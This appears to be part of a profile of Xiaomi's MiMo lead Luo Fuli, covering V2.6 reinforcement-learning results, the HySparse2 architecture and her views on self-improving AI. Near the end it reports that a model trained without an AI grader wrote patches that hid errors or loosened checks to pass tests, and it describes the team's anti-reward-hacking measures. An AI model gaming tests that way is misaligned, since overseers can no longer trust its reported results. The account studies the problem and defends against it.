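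On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Pro improved from 58.4 to 72.6 during RL. Flash, the smaller model, improved from 48.7 to 65.7, well above Pro's starting score. Xiaomi again reported these figures itself, but it also published its RL software, a set of training tasks and a nine-billion-parameter model, so others can at least repeat the method on a small scale.

Luo's claim that this work was harder than DeepSeek's R1 is plausible, because R1 learned mainly from problems whose answers a program can check, while V2.6 had to work inside many different software environments over very long stretches of text. But greater difficulty doesn't make V2.6 as important as R1. Xiaomi presents V2.6 as a step towards models that improve themselves.

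The best outside evidence of where MiMo stood is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. V2.6-Pro scored 46, ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. The leading closed models scored 53. TechNode takes these numbers from Xiaomi's announcement, and Mehta (2026), in *Move over, Claude and ChatGPT*, also reports first place among open-weight models as a claim. The one-point lead is small, and the ranking reflects only September 2026. The seven-point gap to the closed models is more informative.

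### HySparse2 and the plan for V3

Two days after the release, TechNode's *Xiaomi’s MiMo-V3 to adopt new architecture as HySparse2 cuts long-context costs* (2026) reported Luo's announcement that MiMo-V3 would have a new design. V3 was still only a plan at that point. *HySparse2* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of the design. Luo was the team lead and a corresponding author.

An agent often writes a short command and gets back a very long reply, such as a web page or an error log. The model has to process all of it before writing its next word, a stage called prefill. Normally the new text passes through every layer, because each layer computes keys and values from its own input. HySparse2 splits the layers into a lower and an upper half. A full-attention layer $j$ in the upper half takes its keys and values from the input $H_i$ of a layer in the lower half, and only its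 queries from its own input $H_j$:

$$K_j = W_j^K H_i, \qquad V_j = W_j^V H_i, \qquad Q_j = W_j^Q H_j$$

Later tokens use only the keys and values of earlier ones. Input tokens can therefore stop halfway through the model, after 25 of the 49 layers in the test model. Generated tokens still go through all the layers.

The upper half also saves work by having only a few of its layers compare each token with the whole text. These layers pick out the 1,024 most relevant earlier tokens. The layers that follow use only these and the latest 128, and they reuse the same stored keys and values. The previous version, HySparse, picked blocks of 64 neighbouring tokens because early tests showed no real disadvantage, but the disadvantage proved to be large on long agent tasks. In a direct comparison, choosing single tokens instead of blocks raised the score on RULER-v2, a retrieval test, from 49.6 to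 56.1.

Wei and colleagues compared HySparse2 with the design of the V2 series in models of 80 billion parameters, using the same training data. For a text of one million tokens, HySparse2 needs about a fifth of the prefill computation and a cache of 2.7 gigabytes instead of 12.1. At 256,000 tokens it scored 58.5 on RULER-v2, against 35.7 for the older design. Results on general skills were mixed, and HySparse2 did slightly worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 61.9 against 64.4. The savings follow from the design and should carry over to a bigger model, but the quality is less certain because the test models were trained on only about 600 billion tokens, a fiftieth of the number used to pre-train V2.6-Pro.

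### Promotion

A reorganisation in July 2026 widened Luo's role at Xiaomi. On 22 September, the day V2.6 came out, the company announced internally that it had promoted her to level 22. TechNode's *Xiaomi promotes MiMo team lead Luo Fuli to its top job level* (2026) reports this, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost. LatePost attributes the claim that level 22 is Xiaomi's highest rank to an unnamed person familiar with the company.

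## Her public views on open models, self-improving AI and risk

When Luo announced her move to Xiaomi in November 2025, she wrote on WeChat that "intelligence will eventually move from language to the physical world" and that she was at MiMo to help build that future. 华尔街见闻, which quotes the post, adds that her stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. By March 2026 she was also predicting that AI would soon improve itself. That prediction is in some tension with her focus on the physical world, because self-improvement works best where a computer can check results quickly, and physical results are slow and hard to check.

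### From language to the physical world

At Xiaomi's partner conference in December 2025, where she presented MiMo-V2-Flash, Luo said that the next generation of AI systems would need to carry out tasks and perceive every kind of input. To book a train ticket rather than explain how, as a chatbot does, an agent needs memory, planning and decision-making as well as language. She wanted a single system to handle text, images and other inputs, as groundwork for understanding the physical world. This approach also suits Xiaomi, which sells cars and home electronics.

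She explained her thinking more fully in the profile that Peking University published in January 2026. She had seen a small child while walking on campus with younger students. A one-year-old may not be able to speak, she said, but can understand its parents' emotions through eye contact alone, which even the most advanced AI systems cannot yet do. She believes true intelligence comes from observation, feedback and direct interaction with the physical world. A child gets to know the world before learning words, whereas a language model starts with words.

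The example shows that understanding can exist without language, but not that understanding requires a body. There is some evidence that text alone can teach a model a lot about the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to Llama 2, a family of models trained only on text, and fitted a linear formula to the numbers inside the network. The formula could estimate the latitude and longitude of places it had not been fitted on, so the models had learned roughly where those places are from text.

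Luo could reply that knowing where Lisbon is doesn't help anyone catch a ball. Her argument is strongest for skills that people rarely put into words, such as handling objects or noticing that someone is upset, but weaker for mathematics, programming and much of science, where people have written down most of what they know. Models can also get feedback that isn't physical, such as when a program crashes, and her team's biggest project of 2026 relied on feedback of that sort.

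### Why she values OpenClaw

On 27 March 2026, Luo joined a round table at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. The other speakers included Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, which makes GLM. Much of the discussion was about OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework then very popular in China, where it was nicknamed "lobster".

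An agent framework is ordinary software around a language model. It gives the model a task and a list of tools, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the results, including any error messages. The model then generates its next step, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

According to 华尔街见闻, Luo called OpenClaw a revolutionary and disruptive event among AI frameworks. She said that it is open source, so the whole community can help improve it, and that it secures a model's lower limit and raises its upper limit. She didn't explain how it does this in that account, but the cycle may explain it. A weaker model can see its mistake and try again before the user gets a wrong answer, which raises the lower limit. The upper limit rises because the model can search, calculate and run programs instead of relying on what it learned in training.

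She added that in most situations the results were already very close to those of Anthropic's latest Claude model. She presumably meant the results of open models running in OpenClaw, since a framework can't do anything without a model. Her claim is plausible for everyday tasks, where either model can succeed within a few retries. But a good framework also helps closed models, so it doesn't remove the gap on hard tasks. On the Artificial Analysis index in September, MiMo-V2.6-Pro still trailed Claude Opus 5 by nearly five points, according to figures in 凤凰网. The index doesn't test OpenClaw, but the gap makes "very close" look generous as a general description.

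Luo also had a commercial interest in the subject. That same month Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Pro, which it had trained to work in many agent frameworks.

Her team has acted on her case for openness, most visibly by publishing a page about the V2.6 training run. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, called the page one of the coolest public resources on large-scale reinforcement learning. Someone else asked people to imagine OpenAI and Anthropic doing the same.

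### What she means by self-evolution

When asked at the forum about the next twelve months, Luo named "self-evolution" (自进化) as the most important thing on the way to AGI. According to 华尔街见闻's summary of her reasoning, if a strong model in an agent framework has constraints that a computer can verify, it can keep improving its work, learning by itself and finding better solutions.

Suppose an agent has to make a program faster. A set of tests checks that the program still gives the right answers, and a timer measures its speed. The agent writes a new version, runs it, keeps it if it is both correct and faster, and repeats the process without anyone having to judge each attempt. Without a reliable check, the agent could spend hours making the program worse, or make it faster by leaving out half of the work.

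This process improves the program but leaves the model unchanged. "Recursive self-improvement" usually means something more ambitious, in which AI helps build a better AI, which is then better at building the next one. Luo's description covers both, because she speaks of better solutions and also of a model that learns and evolves. The difference matters for her forecast because improving one program after another would be very useful, but each advance only helps produce the next if the improvements go back into the model.

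Luo predicted that large models combined with self-evolving frameworks would speed up scientific research exponentially within one to two years. She expected AI to explore the unknown as a top scientist does, not just replace human labour. The period runs until March 2028, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

Xiaomi has offered an early example, reported by 凤凰网, in which its materials team used V2.6-Pro to look for a substance that captures PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants, from water. The model reviewed papers and patents, proposed designs, checked whether they were new, set up simulations and selected the best candidates. In the simulations, two of its designs adsorbed PFAS a million to ten million times as well as a reference material. The work took two to three days instead of a month. Dou Jinhu, a materials scientist at Peking University, compared the model's performance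 on the task with that of a well-trained doctoral researcher.

This is impressive, but it is one project that the developer chose to publicise, and all of it took place on a computer. A chemist still has to make the material and test it in dirty water. If intelligence needs feedback from reality, as Luo believes, much of science will have to wait for experiments, however quickly models produce ideas. A tenfold saving on one stage is also different from exponential growth, which would require each gain to speed up the next.

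American companies were making similar claims by the summer. In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay called *When AI builds itself*. 机器之心's *Anthropic宣告「递归自我提升」时代到来，LLM如何实现自我进化？* (2026) reports from the essay that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its own software. Its headline says Anthropic has declared that the era of recursive self-improvement has arrived. Chow's *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (2026) is more cautious and reports Anthropic as saying that its Mythos model was edging closer to recursive self-improvement. The cautious version fits the figure better, because a model can write most of the code while people still decide what to build and which experiments to run.

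Anthropic's figure describes work that AI was already doing inside the company, whereas Luo's statement in March was a prediction about science in general. Chow presents the subject as a race between China and the United States. Luo has not done so in her reported remarks on self-evolution, but she told Peking University that over the next ten years she hopes to strengthen China's scientific research and help bring it to the centre of the world stage.

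### Betting the chips on post-training

In April 2026 the podcaster Zhang Xiaojun published a three-and-a-half-hour interview with Luo, 张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录's *138. 对罗福莉3.5小时访谈* (2026). Its full title refers to an enormous change in the AI paradigm, agents' heavy dependence on post-training, the allocation of chips, and 组织平权, which means roughly "equal standing within an organisation".

Agents would need so much post-training because the internet is full of finished programs and articles but has far fewer complete records of someone trying a command, reading the error, looking in the wrong file and finally fixing the problem. Pre-training therefore gives a model little practice at long tasks, and RL can provide that practice.

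A company has a limited number of chips, and any it uses to pre-train a bigger model are not available for RL. Luo's team of several dozen people chose RL for V2.6. According to 凤凰网, she wrote in her September essay, *The Hard Road to Scaling Up RL*, that they had put all their computing power into finding out how far RL could go. They left the pre-trained model and its size unchanged and used about 4,000 GPUs for the RL. She thinks it was probably the largest single RL run in the open-source world so far.

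She summed up the method as "You Only RL Once". The team put everything into one run instead of training separate specialists as it had for V2-Flash. Programming made up 68% of the tasks, visual design 13%, general agent work 12%, cybersecurity 4% and following instructions 3%. The run used 21 different agent frameworks, which should keep the model from depending on how any one of them works.

Mixing the tasks makes it harder to keep the chips busy. Some tasks take five minutes and others take hours, and if every chip has to wait for the slowest attempt, most of them sit idle. The team therefore had the system grade and learn from each attempt as soon as it finished. That alone would have skewed training towards short tasks, so the team also built a scheduler to keep every subject represented.

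凤凰网 reports that Xiaomi describes V2.6 as a key step in exploring recursive self-improvement. The company argues that a model given difficult, checkable tasks and enough computing power can extend its own abilities through trial and feedback.

The description fits the grading best, because an AI agent does part of it and so AI is helping to train AI. The agent also seems to improve the training. In a comparison from the technical report, a model trained without it used more and more text, and its success rate soon levelled off, while the success rate with the agent was still rising at step 52. The model trained without the agent also tended to write bloated patches that hid errors or loosened checks to pass the tests.

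But people did most of the work that a truly recursive process would have to automate. They built more than a thousand training environments, chose the mix of subjects, designed the grader and decided when to stop. The model didn't redesign its own training or build its successor. "Large-scale reinforcement learning with an AI grader" would be a more accurate description. V2.6 is a step towards self-improvement mainly because any future self-improving system would probably need the same infrastructure.

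### What she has said about risk

The 华尔街见闻 accounts of Luo's December speech and March round table, and the Peking University profile, contain no statement by her on AI safety, alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), the misuse of open models, regulation or slowing down. The title of the long April interview doesn't mention these subjects either, though the conversation may have covered them. Her views on them can't be determined from this material.

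Her team's technical work touches on one safety problem, reward hacking. For V2-Flash, the team removed the solutions from the projects' histories. For V2.6, according to 凤凰网, it also deleted logs and leftover patches, cut the training environments off from the internet, and used an agent dedicated to finding hacks to screen the tasks. These measures make it less likely that training rewards cheating. They don't affect what people do with a model after its release or settle whether people could control an AI that really did improve itself.

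Misuse is a practical question for V2.6 because its training included cybersecurity. The model practised on real vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that finds bugs in open-source software by running it on large numbers of unusual inputs. Fixed rules checked whether the model had correctly identified the type of flaw and where the program crashed. Programmers need this skill to repair software, but attackers can also use it to break in. The company behind a closed model can block a user who does that. Xiaomi has published the weights of V2.6, so anyone can keep a copy, retrain it and run it outside Xiaomi's control.
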